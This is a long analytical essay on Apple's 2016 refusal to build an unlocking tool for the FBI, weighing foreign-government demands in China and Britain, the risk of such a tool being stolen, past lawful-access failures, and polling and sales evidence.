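Prosecutors used China to argue that Apple already adapted to foreign governments. According to Apple's figures, China asked for information about more than 4,000 iPhones in the first half of 2015, and Apple produced data 74 percent of the time. Prosecutors also cited reports that Apple had moved Chinese users' iCloud data onto state-owned servers in August 2014 and sold an iPhone in China with a Wi-Fi standard that the government required. They argued that foreign pressure on Apple came from its decision to do business abroad, and that the order would change "neither the carrots nor the sticks" available to foreign states.

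Apple replied that the figures concerned ordinary legal requests, which had never required it to write software to undermine its users' security. Federighi swore that Apple used the same security protocols everywhere and had never made user data "more technologically accessible" to any government. Apple's answer was fair, though limited. Storing data locally and supporting a local Wi-Fi standard are real concessions, but neither gives a government a way past the phone's passcode.

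In April 2016 Sewell told another House hearing that China had asked for the iPhone's source code and that Apple had refused (Fortune, 2016). China made this demand without any American precedent. A government that gets the source code can study it for flaws, but it cannot make an iPhone run altered software without Apple's signing key.

Apple made a much larger concession two years later. A cybersecurity law that took effect in June 2017 pushed foreign companies to store Chinese customers' data in China. On 28 February 2018, Apple handed iCloud operations in mainland China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. It also moved the encryption keys for those accounts to China. Apple said it kept control of the keys and had created no backdoor. But the New York Times reported in 2021 that Apple had given GCBD legal ownership of the data, and that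 the Chinese authorities sent their demands for data to GCBD.

This arrangement undercut an argument in a footnote to Vance's testimony. Vance wrote that any foreign government seeking information from an American company would have to make a treaty request or apply to a federal court, so Washington could refuse requests that would lead to human rights violations. Judging by the prosecutors' own figures, China was already sending some requests straight to Apple. After 2018 the Chinese authorities did not need American permission even for the contents of an account, because they could apply to a Chinese company under Chinese law.

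China's two requests differed in whether Apple already had what China wanted. Apple held the keys to most iCloud data, so China only had to bring those keys under its jurisdiction. Apple did not have a program that defeated the passcode limits on a phone, and there is no public evidence that China got one from it. This supports Apple's worry about creating new ways to unlock phones. It also suggests that China did not need an American precedent, because its laws and the size of its market were enough.

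### The British notices

In January 2025 the British government used its 2016 law to serve Apple with a notice targeting Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional iCloud setting introduced in December 2022. When ADP is off, Apple holds the keys to a user's iCloud data and can decrypt it in response to a warrant. When it is on, the keys to backups, photos, notes and most other data stay on the user's devices, and Apple cannot read that data. Apple still holds the keys for mail, contacts and calendars. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February 2025 and reported that it covered users anywhere in the world.

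Apple stopped offering ADP in Britain that month. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) suggests that Apple effectively complied by doing so, since it can read the data of any British user without the setting. But this would not have satisfied a demand that covered the whole world.

The American government then objected on behalf of its own citizens. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. President Donald Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that Britain had served a second notice, this time limited to British users.

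Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a complaint that the group filed against the British government in March 2025 with Liberty and two other claimants. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal considered it together with Apple's own claim, and three judges ruled on a preliminary question on 19 November 2026 in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The government had argued that merely confirming that a notice existed would damage national security. The judges rejected this argument and stated openly that the government had given Apple a notice.

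The tribunal inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind reports in The Times and the Financial Times, so officially confirming the order would tell the government's adversaries little. It said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

The judges agreed to keep the notice's content secret for now and are due to hear whether it is lawful in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Apple questions whether the law can be used at all to regulate the security features a company offers. It also argues that the notice may interfere with European human rights more than its aim requires. As of 21 November 2026, new users in Britain still could not turn on ADP. Apple has told existing users that they will have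 to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but had not set a deadline by that date. Apple says the setting remains available everywhere else, though it does not specify on its support pages whether that includes accounts that GCBD runs in mainland China.

The British case is the strongest evidence for Apple's prediction about foreign governments. A close American ally reportedly sought access to far more data than the FBI had wanted in 2016, and the press found out within weeks despite the legal secrecy. Other governments are likely to learn of such arrangements too. Martin notes that in 2018 technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had themselves argued that the details of any access scheme would probably become public.

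But Britain acted under its own law, nine years after the FBI case ended without a ruling. The American protests also show that a company's home government can sometimes help it resist, at least on behalf of that government's own citizens. Trump's objection in 2025 was inconsistent with his position in 2016, when he called for a boycott of Apple because it would not help the FBI, but it still seems to have helped narrow the British demand.

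### Complying once and refusing later

Apple's claim that it would have no principled ground for a later refusal is too strong, because companies often grant some requests and refuse others. The US government noted that Apple had received about 27,000 requests about devices in the first half of 2015 and supplied data in roughly 60 percent of cases. Apple gave China device information but refused to give it the source code. For years it opened older phones for American investigators, then objected to doing so in a Brooklyn case. Apple could also have distinguished the San Bernardino order from a demand to open a dissident's phone, because the San Bernardino user was dead, the phone's owner had consented, and a judge had approved the search.

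But a foreign court need not accept such distinctions. Chinese law does not excuse a company because its American cooperation was more carefully supervised, and a company with staff and sales in China must obey the law there or be ready to leave. In 2016, Apple had the more useful answer that it did not have the tool. If it had written the program, it could no longer have given that answer in any country.

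Authorities also treat past help as a reason for more help. American prosecutors argued in 2016 that Apple could handle unlocking orders because it had complied with them for years. Vance wanted phone makers "to maintain their ability" to open phones, pointing to the older iPhones that Apple could unlock. The British government made almost the same argument after the November 2026 ruling. Martin reports that a spokesperson said Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for several years, and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". For an account with ADP switched on, Apple would have to get back keys it no longer holds. These officials treated Apple's past cooperation as normal, so better encryption looked like a withdrawal of help, but none of them argued that Apple had bound itself by helping before.

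Apple has argued both sides of whether a company can keep a limit in place. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would turn each photo into a short numerical fingerprint and compare it with a list from child-protection organisations. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the images and report confirmed cases.

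More than 90 civil society groups objected that governments could demand searches for other material, such as political images. Apple promised to refuse such demands. It also planned to use only fingerprints that at least two organisations in different jurisdictions had supplied, so that no single government could add one.

Apple postponed the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022. Neuenschwander explained the decision in an August 2023 letter to a child-safety campaign. He wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings and risk a "slippery slope of unintended consequences", because a search for one type of content could lead to searches for others. Critics had made a similar argument to Apple two years earlier. There is no public evidence that a government had asked Apple to widen the list, so the episode is mainly evidence of what Apple came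 to believe after much bad publicity.

The record moderately supports a narrower claim than Apple's. A company that grants one request can still refuse the next, but refusing will be harder once it has the ability to comply and a history of using it.

### Use for repression

Some governments use companies' data and unlocking tools against their critics. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities account information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a description of official censorship instructions to a website abroad. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Serbian police had used equipment from Cellebrite to unlock the phones of a journalist and activists, and had then put spyware on some of the phones. Apple feared that the FBI's program would be used in a very similar way, although the tool in Serbia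 came from another company.

There is less evidence about Apple's own customers. No public case ties the transfer of Chinese iCloud accounts to the arrest of a particular dissident, though the secrecy of Chinese investigations would make such a link hard to find. Some of Apple's other concessions have helped the Chinese authorities more visibly. In 2017 Apple removed apps for getting around internet censorship from its Chinese app store. In October 2019, during the protests in Hong Kong, it removed a map app that showed where the police were.

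Prosecutors answered that "lawful process in America cannot be confined by potential lawless oppression elsewhere". They were right that foreign abuse cannot always be decisive. If it were, telephone companies could not build networks that police can tap, because repressive governments use the same kind of equipment. But a court or legislature can still count foreign abuse as a harm, especially when the maker sells the same product worldwide and the victims would have no vote in the matter.

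### What an American order would have changed

Since Apple never had to write the program, nobody can say for certain how other governments would have reacted to it. The prosecutors' point about incentives and threats is probably their best. China could already threaten Apple's sales and factories before the order, and the order would not have changed that. But it would have made it easier for Apple to give in. A request that would have required the company to spend weeks building something it considered dangerous might have taken minutes once the program existed.

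An order would also have made it harder for American officials to object to foreign demands. At the March 2016 hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren told Comey that China had removed a requirement for backdoors from its new counterterrorism law, which she credited to a strong international norm against weakening security. She added that the American, Canadian, German and Japanese ambassadors had reportedly just sent China a joint letter about its newer plans. Comey said he did not remember thinking about China in the San Bernardino case, but he acknowledged "international implications".

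Lofgren probably gave the norm too much credit. The final Chinese law still required telecom and internet companies to help the authorities with decryption. An official, Li Shouwei, defended this as basically the same as what other major countries did. Li might well have made the same defense whatever American courts decided, but a ruling against Apple would have made the comparison more convincing.

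Apple's forecasts of further demands have held up better than its explanation of what would cause them. American prosecutors were almost certain to ask again, and foreign governments, some with a record of repression, did ask. But the foreign governments acted for their own reasons and mostly under their own laws. An order in 2016 would probably have made foreign demands somewhat easier to meet and somewhat harder for Washington to oppose. There is little evidence of a larger effect. Apple's own access to user data seems to have mattered more. China gained legal control over iCloud data to which Apple held the keys, and Britain issued its notice after Apple had let users keep sole control of their keys.

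## The argument that the tool would become a target for attackers

Apple also had a security argument, which would hold even if no foreign government followed the FBI's example. Apple expected more orders, so it reasoned that it would have to keep the unlocking program, or at least a routine for making and signing it. Thieves or spies could then steal what it kept, or someone could misuse it. A theft would endanger far more phones than Farook's, and that harm would outweigh anything investigators gained.

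Prosecutors answered that the program would run on only one phone, and that Apple could guard it and then destroy it. This argument was mostly right for a single phone, but it was much less convincing for hundreds of them.

### The work Apple described

Apple called the program "GovtOS". emptywheel's *Working Thread, Apple Response* (2016), a blog post that quotes Apple's February motion at length, gives Neuenschwander's sworn estimate that the work would have taken six to ten people two to four weeks, or 12 to 40 person-weeks if they worked full time. The team would have consisted of engineers from the core operating system group, a quality assurance engineer, a project manager, and someone to write documents or tools. According to MacRumors, Apple would also have had to write detailed documentation, develop encryption procedures and log the whole process. In its March reply, Apple objected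 to sending its engineers into "a super-secure facility" to do this.

For security, who would have done the work matters more than how much work it was. In his March statement, filed with Hanna's exhibits, Neuenschwander swore that only a limited set of employees had the necessary expertise. They would have to stop their usual work securing the iPhone, and anyone who learned their names could threaten or coerce them to get the program. He noted that intelligence agencies often classify the names of people with access to such material. Keeping the team small would make it easier to watch, but would also make each member a more valuable target.

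The government thought Apple could save time by starting from existing software, which FBI electronics engineer Stacey Perino described in the *Declaration of Stacey Perino in Support of Government's Reply* (2016). A bug in the start-up code of the iPhone 3GS and iPhone 4 had let Cellebrite and the FBI load their own passcode-guessing tools into those phones' temporary memory. Apple fixed the bug with the iPhone 4S in 2011. The guessing code was public, and the FBI had recently bypassed the signature checks on an iPhone 6 Plus and run the code there with minor changes. It found the passcode without triggering any delays. On an iPad with a newer system, the same code triggered the delays and would probably have erased the device.

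Neuenschwander replied that Apple would have to inspect any outside code for malware and then adapt and test it, so using it would save no time. He may well have been right about the labour, but Perino's evidence also bears on the danger of theft. Much of the necessary code was already in circulation, but attackers lacked Apple's signature. A thief who took only unsigned code from Apple would have saved some work but still could not have used it to open a locked iPhone 5c.

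### Why the program would run on only one phone

When an iPhone installs system software, it first sends information to an Apple server. By Perino's account, this includes a digital fingerprint of each component, a random number used only once, and a 64-bit identifier unique to that phone's processor. The server returns a software package with a signature that covers all of these. The phone then checks the signature against a public key permanently built into its hardware.

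Changing the identifier therefore invalidates the signature, and making a new signature requires a private key that nobody can feasibly calculate from the public key. Perino also suggested that Apple could write the identifier into the program itself, which would compare it with the phone's own identifier and quit if they differed.

Prosecutors said a stolen copy could unlock only Farook's phone, but they did not emphasise that the random number gives some further protection. If Apple had used its normal process, the copy should not have loaded a second time even on that phone, because the phone would have sent a new number and required it back.

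Neuenschwander called Perino's description inaccurate. He said Apple writes one operating system for each model, not for each phone, and adds the signature for an individual phone during installation. GovtOS would therefore have been a general program with a signature for one phone. Apple "or a malicious actor with sufficient access" could have adapted it to another phone in a few minutes.

Both engineers could be right, because they were considering different attackers. An outsider who stole the signed file would have gained almost nothing. An insider, or an intruder who could make Apple's systems sign a new copy, could have opened any phone of that model that had a numeric passcode. In the passage that Apple quoted from their brief supporting the company, the security experts compared a signed update to a "skeleton key" only if it was "not truly limited to a single device".

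### Keeping or destroying the program

Neuenschwander considered it "unrealistic" to truly destroy the program, which the U.S. Department of Justice had suggested doing. Even if Apple managed it, he expected the company to keep its records and logs in case it had to defend its methods in court, and anyone who obtained those could use them as "a roadmap" for rebuilding the program.

Apple's lawyers also argued, in a passage emptywheel quotes, that a criminal defendant may challenge the reliability of the method that produced the evidence. In 2012 an appeals court had set aside a ruling that denied a defendant access to FBI software, and Minnesota's highest court had upheld an order to disclose a breathalyser's source code. Destroying the program might even cause a prosecution to fail. In a 1993 case, the Ninth Circuit had approved dismissing charges because officials had, in bad faith, failed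 to preserve laboratory equipment.

The argument was fairly weak in Farook's case because he would never stand trial, although a friend who had bought two of the rifles was facing charges. The argument was much stronger in cases where state and local prosecutors wanted to open suspects' phones, because many of those suspects would go on trial.

Repeated orders would also have made it impractical to destroy the program after each use. Five prosecutors' offices and laboratories had reported about 450 locked devices. Rebuilding the program for each one would have taken one person 5,400 to 18,000 weeks, or roughly 100 to 350 years, while using a stored copy would have taken minutes per device. Apple could have rebuilt the program faster from its records, but then the records would have been worth stealing. MacRumors reported that Apple expected to need full-time staff in a new "hacking" department,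 and such a department would keep its tools.

The Justice Department wrote that Apple could tell the world the software did not apply to other devices "without lawful court orders". That wording left room for further orders, and prosecutors who expected to seek them could hardly rely on destroying the software as a lasting protection.

### The secrets Apple already guards

The US government had a better answer. Prosecutors argued that Apple already protected its source code and its signing key, which they called "the keys to the kingdom", and that "If Apple can guard them, it can guard this". Someone with the signing key could sign spyware or an unlocking program for any iPhone model, so storing GovtOS just as securely would add little to the existing risk. Apple replied that its platform was under constant attack, but that is also a reason to worry about the signing key, and it does not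 show that GovtOS would be a greater danger.

A later leak partly undermined the government's comparison by showing that Apple had failed to guard one of the two secrets prosecutors cited. In February 2018 someone posted the source code of the iPhone's start-up software on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It came from iOS 9, the generation of the system on Farook's phone. Vice's technology site, Motherboard, reported that a low-level Apple employee had taken the code in 2016, the same year prosecutors cited it, and shared it with friends. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the other secret, Apple's system signing key. The key is probably easier to protect because only machines need to use it, whereas many engineers have to read source code.

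Other companies have lost control of signing keys or certificates. Apple told the court that in March 2016 attackers used a digital certificate to make Macs trust malicious software. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to forge log-in credentials and read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. In 2024 a federal review board reported that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. Apple's good record of protecting its own key therefore does not guarantee that the key will stay secure.

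Apple's server already makes enormous numbers of signatures, because it signs a package whenever an iPhone updates its system. A few thousand more to comply with new orders would hardly affect the key's security. The orders would, however, change what people at Apple could ask the server to sign. Some of them would need standing authority to approve software that removes a phone's protections, based on paperwork from hundreds of police forces and courts. Susan Landau, a cybersecurity scholar who testified to the House in March 2016, warned that "routinization will make it too easy for a sophisticated enemy".

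Some evidence suggests that routine requests are a weak point. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in 2021. Such requests do not need a judge's approval. A fake unlocking order would be harder to pass off, because Apple could check it with the court and would need the phone itself. Still, employees who handle unlocking orders every day would probably look at each one less closely than a team handling its first.

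An argument that one unlocking is safe does not settle whether a permanent service would be, because small risks can add up over many unlockings. Suppose each unlocking independently carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an attacker in. Over 450 unlockings, the chance of at least one breach would be about 36 percent. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about 4 percent. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has a sound basis for real ones.

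The government also undercut its own reassurance in a footnote. Prosecutors wrote that Apple could instead give the FBI its source code and signing key if it wanted to save its programmers' time. They cited a 2014 decision that upheld sanctions against Lavabit, an email provider that had resisted orders involving its private encryption keys. Apple rightly called the security implications "catastrophic", because the FBI would have gained the power to sign software for every iPhone, and attackers could have tried to steal the key from the FBI as well as from Apple.

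### The Clipper chip

Neither side could point to an earlier program quite like GovtOS, so much of the wider debate drew on other systems with built-in government access. The best-known early example is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls while letting investigators listen with legal authority. The National Security Agency designed it, and two federal agencies were each to hold half of every chip's key.

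With each call, the chip sent a 128-bit block of data that contained the chip's identity and an encrypted copy of the call's key. Investigators needed this block to decrypt the call. The receiving chip worked only if a 16-bit check value in the block was correct, which was meant to stop users from leaving the block out.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how to get around this in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 values, so a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. On the device Blaze tested, this took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then use the chip's strong encryption, and investigators could learn nothing useful from the block.

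Blaze's method evaded the government's access but did not let a stranger listen to someone else's calls. There is no known case of anyone stealing the stored keys, though few people bought the chip and the government abandoned the plan within a few years. The episode is good evidence that even an expert agency can make a basic mistake in designing an access system, but it is poor evidence about the risk of theft.

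### The Athens phone-tapping affair

Intruders did use built-in wiretap access in Greece. Ericsson had supplied Vodafone Greece with telephone switches whose software included lawful wiretap functions, but Vodafone had not bought the companion system for ordering and recording those taps. In mid-2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, unknown intruders installed about 6,500 lines of their own code on the switches. The code turned on the wiretap functions, copied calls to a set of prepaid phones and hid its own activity.

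The intruders listened to about 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and senior security officials. They went unnoticed until January 2005, when an update to their code caused text messages to fail. Ericsson's engineers investigated the fault and found the code in March. The Greek authorities later fined Vodafone €76 million, and in 2015 they issued an arrest warrant for a man they believed to be a CIA officer. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed how the intrusion worked in *The Athens Affair* (2007).

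This case supports Apple's argument quite well. Engineers had built a capability for lawful use, and someone else used it against the country's own government. But the capability was running in a live network, where an intruder could control it remotely and tap many phones at once. GovtOS would have been on Apple's premises, and an attacker would also have needed physical possession of each phone. The prosecutors made a similar point, saying that Apple's most alarming examples of cybercrime involved networks rather than physical devices.

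### Salt Typhoon

The largest known case involves American carriers. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of companies including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The newspaper said the hackers might have had access for months to the systems that the 1994 wiretap law requires for court-ordered taps.

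In November 2024 the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance, which Chinese intelligence could use to learn which of its agents the United States was watching. In December a White House official put the number of affected American carriers at nine, and CISA advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging. By August 2025 the FBI had counted about 200 affected American organisations and victims in some 80 countries.

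American and allied agencies reported that month that the group had mostly got in through known flaws in routers and other network equipment. The public record still doesn't show how much the wiretap systems helped the hackers eavesdrop. The systems may have been a main tool, or just one more set of valuable records that the hackers reached after getting in elsewhere. A federal review board was investigating, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 before they reported.

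Even on the narrower reading, a foreign intelligence service reached records that existed because the carriers conducted lawful surveillance. That supports Apple's claim that such systems attract capable attackers. The published evidence does not establish the stronger claim, often made in the press, that the 1994 law gave the hackers their way in.

### The systems that held

People remember Clipper, Athens and Salt Typhoon because they failed, but an estimate of the chance of failure would also have to count systems that are not known to have failed. Carriers in most developed countries have run wiretap systems for decades, and only a handful of serious breaches are publicly known. Apple took data off locked iPhones for investigators for years, and there is no public report that a criminal stole its method.

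Nobody has such a count, and the number of failures is just as uncertain. Successful spies do not report their breaches, and the Athens intruders might have stayed hidden much longer if their update had worked. The known cases disprove the claim that lawful access systems are safe because serious organisations run them. But they do not show how often such systems fail, so a court or legislature cannot use them to estimate how likely a theft from Apple would have been.

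### Engineers on both sides

In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 13 other specialists, including Blaze and Landau, relied mainly on engineering principles. They were responding to calls for "exceptional access", meaning a guaranteed way for governments to read encrypted data. They had three main technical objections:

- Exceptional access conflicts with good practice, such as deleting a message's key after use so that a later theft exposes nothing.
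- It makes systems more complex, and complexity breeds security flaws.
- It concentrates valuable keys in places that attackers will then target.

The report predates the San Bernardino case, and some of its objections apply to the case better than others. Deleting old keys matters for messages in transit, but Farook's data was stored on a phone that had to keep its key. The FBI's program would have added little complexity, since it would have removed two protections and added one channel for entering passcodes. The objection about concentrated targets applies best, because all later orders would have gone through one team at Apple. The specialists also complained, reasonably, that officials had offered no detailed design to test, but without one their own analysis had to stay general.

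A committee of the US National Academies, which included cryptographers and people with law enforcement and intelligence experience, took a more neutral position in *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018). It accepted that exceptional access weakens security to some degree and that doing without it hampers investigations to some degree. It set out eight questions for judging any proposal, on matters such as effectiveness, security risks and international effects, but did not recommend for or against access. The committee also heard from engineers who thought a reasonably secure design was possible.

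Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a design in which each phone encrypts its own passcode with the maker's public key and stores the result. An investigator with a warrant and the phone in hand sends the encrypted passcode to the maker, which decrypts it with a private key it keeps in a vault. Opening the phone this way permanently disables it for normal use, so the owner would notice and nobody could tamper with the evidence. Ozzie argued that companies already protect their signing keys in much the same way.

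The computer scientist Eran Tromer soon described an attack on the design. A thief could copy the encrypted passcode from a stolen phone onto a fake one and arrange for the police to seize the fake. The police would obtain the passcode from the maker and type it in, and the fake phone would send it to the thief. A designer could probably add a defence against this, but the maker would still have to use its private key every time the police needed to open a phone.

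Stefan Savage of the University of California, San Diego, tried to avoid that weakness in *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018). In his proposal, a protected component in the phone stores the passcode and releases it only to someone who has had physical control of the phone for a long period, such as 72 hours. They also need an authorisation code from the maker that works only for that phone. An attacker who broke into the maker's records would still have to seize each phone and wait, which would make secret searches and mass surveillance difficult. Savage's approach deals with theft better than the 2016 order did, but it needs special hardware, and no company has tested it on a large scale.

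Some critics of exceptional access also came to see locked phones as the easier case. In 2019 a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research organisation, suggested that the debate focus on data stored on phones rather than on messages in transit. Its members included Landau and Ronald Rivest, who had both co-written *Keys Under Doormats*. The group did not endorse a design or say that a safe one existed.

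### Harm and benefit

The need to hold each phone also limits how much harm an attacker could have done by stealing the tool from Apple. Cook spoke of hundreds of millions of locks, but Consumer Reports estimated that thieves stole about 2.1 million phones of all makes in the United States in 2014. The most worrying attackers would have been governments, whose police and border guards can take a phone from a journalist or a visiting executive. Comey also believed that the method would not work on newer models, so the number of vulnerable phones would have fallen as people replaced them, unless later orders covered newer models too.

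The benefit was also smaller than officials claimed. The FBI repeatedly said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 financial year. In May 2018 it admitted it had counted many devices more than once, and the Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Investigators could also open a growing share of locked phones with commercial tools, so they had less to gain from Apple's help.

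But those tools are targets too. In January 2017 Motherboard reported that a hacker had taken 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite, and the next month the hacker published what appeared to be some of the firm's phone-cracking code. The iPhone code closely resembled software already available to hobbyists, and the leak did little visible damage. Apple's refusal to build GovtOS therefore moved some of the danger of a stolen unlocking tool to firms with fewer resources than Apple. But these firms' tools become obsolete, as the one used on Farook's phone did within months, while Apple could have kept signing new versions of its own. That is the best reason to think a permanent unlocking service at Apple would have been more dangerous.

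## Customer trust and the cost of refusing

Prosecutors thought Apple had refused in order to protect its sales, not because it feared the tool would be stolen. Apple's motive has little bearing on the security argument, but it matters a good deal for predicting whether another company in its position would also refuse.

### The marketing accusation

In its February motion, the U.S. Department of Justice blamed the refusal on Apple's business model and marketing, and wrote that Apple had designed and marketed its products "to allow technology, rather than the law, to control access" to data. The department's best evidence was a passage on Apple's website. It told customers that Apple, "unlike our competitors", could not bypass their passcodes and so could not respond to warrants for data on phones running iOS 8, the 2014 version of its operating system. Prosecutors argued that harm to Apple's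 marketing was not a legal burden, and that Apple could explain to customers that responsible companies obey court orders.

Apple called the claim that it had developed its encryption for marketing "reckless and unfounded." Since introducing the encryption in 2014, Apple had produced 627 advertisements in the United States and about 1,793 worldwide, and none had promoted the phone's ability to block police requests. Apple also quoted Comey, who had told Congress that he did not question the company's motive. In Brooklyn, Orenstein had rejected the government's claim that Apple was only worried about public relations.

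Counting advertisements is a narrow answer, because Apple told customers on its website what the advertisements left out. Apple also had more to gain from privacy than some rivals because, as the Indian news site BOOM pointed out, it does not make its money from customers' data the way Google and Facebook do. Prosecutors were probably right that privacy was part of what Apple sold, but they had little evidence that this was its only reason for refusing.

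A commercial motive would not make Apple's security argument false, because whether an intruder could get Apple's server to sign a second copy of the program depends on how the server works. Specialists outside Apple were also worried. The *Brief of Amici Curiae iPhone Security and Applied Cryptography Experts* (2016) argued that the order could undermine public trust in automatic security updates. Customer trust is partly a security matter because people who suspect that an update contains government software may put off installing it, which leaves known flaws open to attackers.

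A company's motive for refusing helps predict whether it will keep refusing. A company that refuses purely on principle is likely to continue even when refusing hurts its business, while one that refuses partly because customers reward it will probably give way where refusing would lose it more business than it gains. Apple's record fits the second motive better, since it fought the FBI in 2016 but moved its Chinese customers' iCloud keys to China two years later.

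### What the polls found

Two polls taken on almost the same days in February 2016 had opposite results on whether Americans backed Apple. In Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016), interviewers told people that the FBI considered the phone important to its investigation and that Apple said unlocking it could compromise other users' security. Most people with an opinion wanted Apple to unlock it. Ipsos' *Apple and the FBI Topline 2.23.2016* (2016), from a poll for Reuters, included only Apple's reasons, such as the risk of "opening the door for hackers", and more people agreed with Apple than disagreed.

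iMediaEthics' *Dueling Polls by Pew and Reuters/Ipsos* blamed the wording of both questions and concluded that neither result could be trusted. It also noted that Pew had used the telephone and Ipsos had worked online. Wording that favours one side cannot be the whole explanation, though. A telephone poll described in Rasmussen Reports' *Is Apple Right To Challenge The FBI?* (2016) also gave only Apple's reason, that all its customers' privacy might be at stake, and half of the respondents still disagreed with the company. But Rasmussen's question called Farook one of "the terrorists who committed the massacre", where Ipsos wrote "one of the shooters", and it did not mention hackers.

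In March, a poll by NBC News and the Wall Street Journal gave reasons for both sides at more equal length. According to NBC News' *Americans Divided on Whether Apple Should Help FBI*, respondents could say that Apple should cooperate because national security was at stake and the government "should have access to all information available", or that it should refuse because the government would use the tool in other cases and hackers or foreign governments might find it easier to steal data. The sweeping claim about "all information" may have put some people off the FBI's side. Chew (2016), in *A New Poll Shows the Apple-Government Fight Has Split America*, treated the result as a tie, given the margin of error. CBS News' *Apple isn't backing down on iPhone privacy battle* reported another close result later that month, this time with the FBI slightly ahead.

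| Poll (2016) | Respondents | Sided with the FBI | Sided with Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports, 17–18 February | 1,000 likely voters | 50% | 36% |
| Pew Research Center, 18–21 February | 1,002 adults | 51% | 38% |
| Ipsos for Reuters, 19–23 February | 1,284 adults | 35% | 46% |
| NBC News and Wall Street Journal, 3–6 March | 1,200 registered voters | 42% | 47% |
| CBS News and New York Times, March | more than 1,000 people | 50% | 45% |

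Some of the polls also described the order inaccurately. WUNC's *Poll* (2016) cautioned that Pew had asked about "unlocking" the phone, which was not quite what the judge had ordered. Gruber (2016), a blogger who writes about Apple, made the same complaint about the CBS poll. He also noted that more than eight in ten of its respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that Apple's help would set a precedent, as Apple had warned. Half of the respondents wanted Apple to unlock the phone, so at least three in ten must have held both views.

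Apple had more reason to care about its own customers, who were also split. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* found that 47 percent of iPhone owners wanted the company to comply and 43 percent did not. The sample included only about 350 iPhone owners, so the difference is well within the margin of error.

### Boycott and sales

On 19 February Donald Trump, then the leading Republican candidate for president, told his followers to "Boycott all Apple products" until the company helped. He also promised to use only his Samsung phone in the meantime (Fortune, 2016). Three months later, *Donald Trump Owns Apple Stock, Despite Calls for iPhone Boycott* (Reisinger, 2016) reported that Trump had kept his Apple shares.

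Most customers said the dispute would not affect what they bought. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Apple’s Fight With the FBI Isn’t Keeping People From Wanting an iPhone*, reported a March survey of 2,001 Americans in which 51 percent said it made no difference and 19 percent said they were more likely to buy an iPhone. The other 30 percent would include anyone it had put off. The investment bank Piper Jaffray found that most people's opinion of Apple was unchanged and that equal numbers thought better and worse of it, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple’s fight with the FBI does nothing to harm its brand*.

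Apple's stand did not give it a clear lead in reputation either. Fortune's *Apple No Better At Keeping Data Private Than Its Competitors* (2016) reported that most Americans trusted Apple to protect their data from hackers, but no more than they trusted Google, Amazon or Microsoft. The FBI's eventual success in unlocking the phone may have worried customers more than Apple's refusal. In an April poll for Fortune (2016), 49 percent of voters said the FBI's success had made them more concerned about the privacy of their data, and 14 percent said it had made them less concerned.

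Apple's revenue fell 13 percent to $50.6 billion in the first quarter of 2016, its first year-on-year decline since 2003. But Apple had forecast between $50 billion and $53 billion on 26 January, three weeks before the court order. Sales also fell much faster in Greater China (26 percent) than in the Americas (10 percent), where a boycott should have hurt most. A large loss from refusing is therefore very unlikely, but a gain or loss of a percent or two could easily be hidden in figures like these, so nobody can show whether refusing raised or lowered Apple's sales.

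### The companies that took Apple's side

Apple's largest American rivals supported its refusal, though they could have exploited it by advertising their own willingness to help the police. Apple's (2016) list of supporting briefs includes a joint brief from 15 companies, among them Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and another from 17 smaller ones, including Airbnb, eBay and Twitter. AT&T filed separately, although phone carriers have to build networks that police can tap. Samsung is not on the list, but its phones ran Google's Android, so a customer who switched to Samsung in protest would have been using software from a company that agreed with Apple.

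Intel, a chipmaker, filed its own brief. Chris Young, who ran its security business, told Reuters, in a report carried by the Lincoln Daily News, that "we can't have the government mandating how we build and design our products". His objection covers any design mandate, whether or not it weakens encryption, so chipmakers could raise it against requirements for remote attestation or disablement.

The FBI had fewer supporters than Apple, mainly police groups and the families of four victims, according to Fortune (2016). Salihin Kondoker, whose wife was injured in the attack, wrote to the court in support of Apple.

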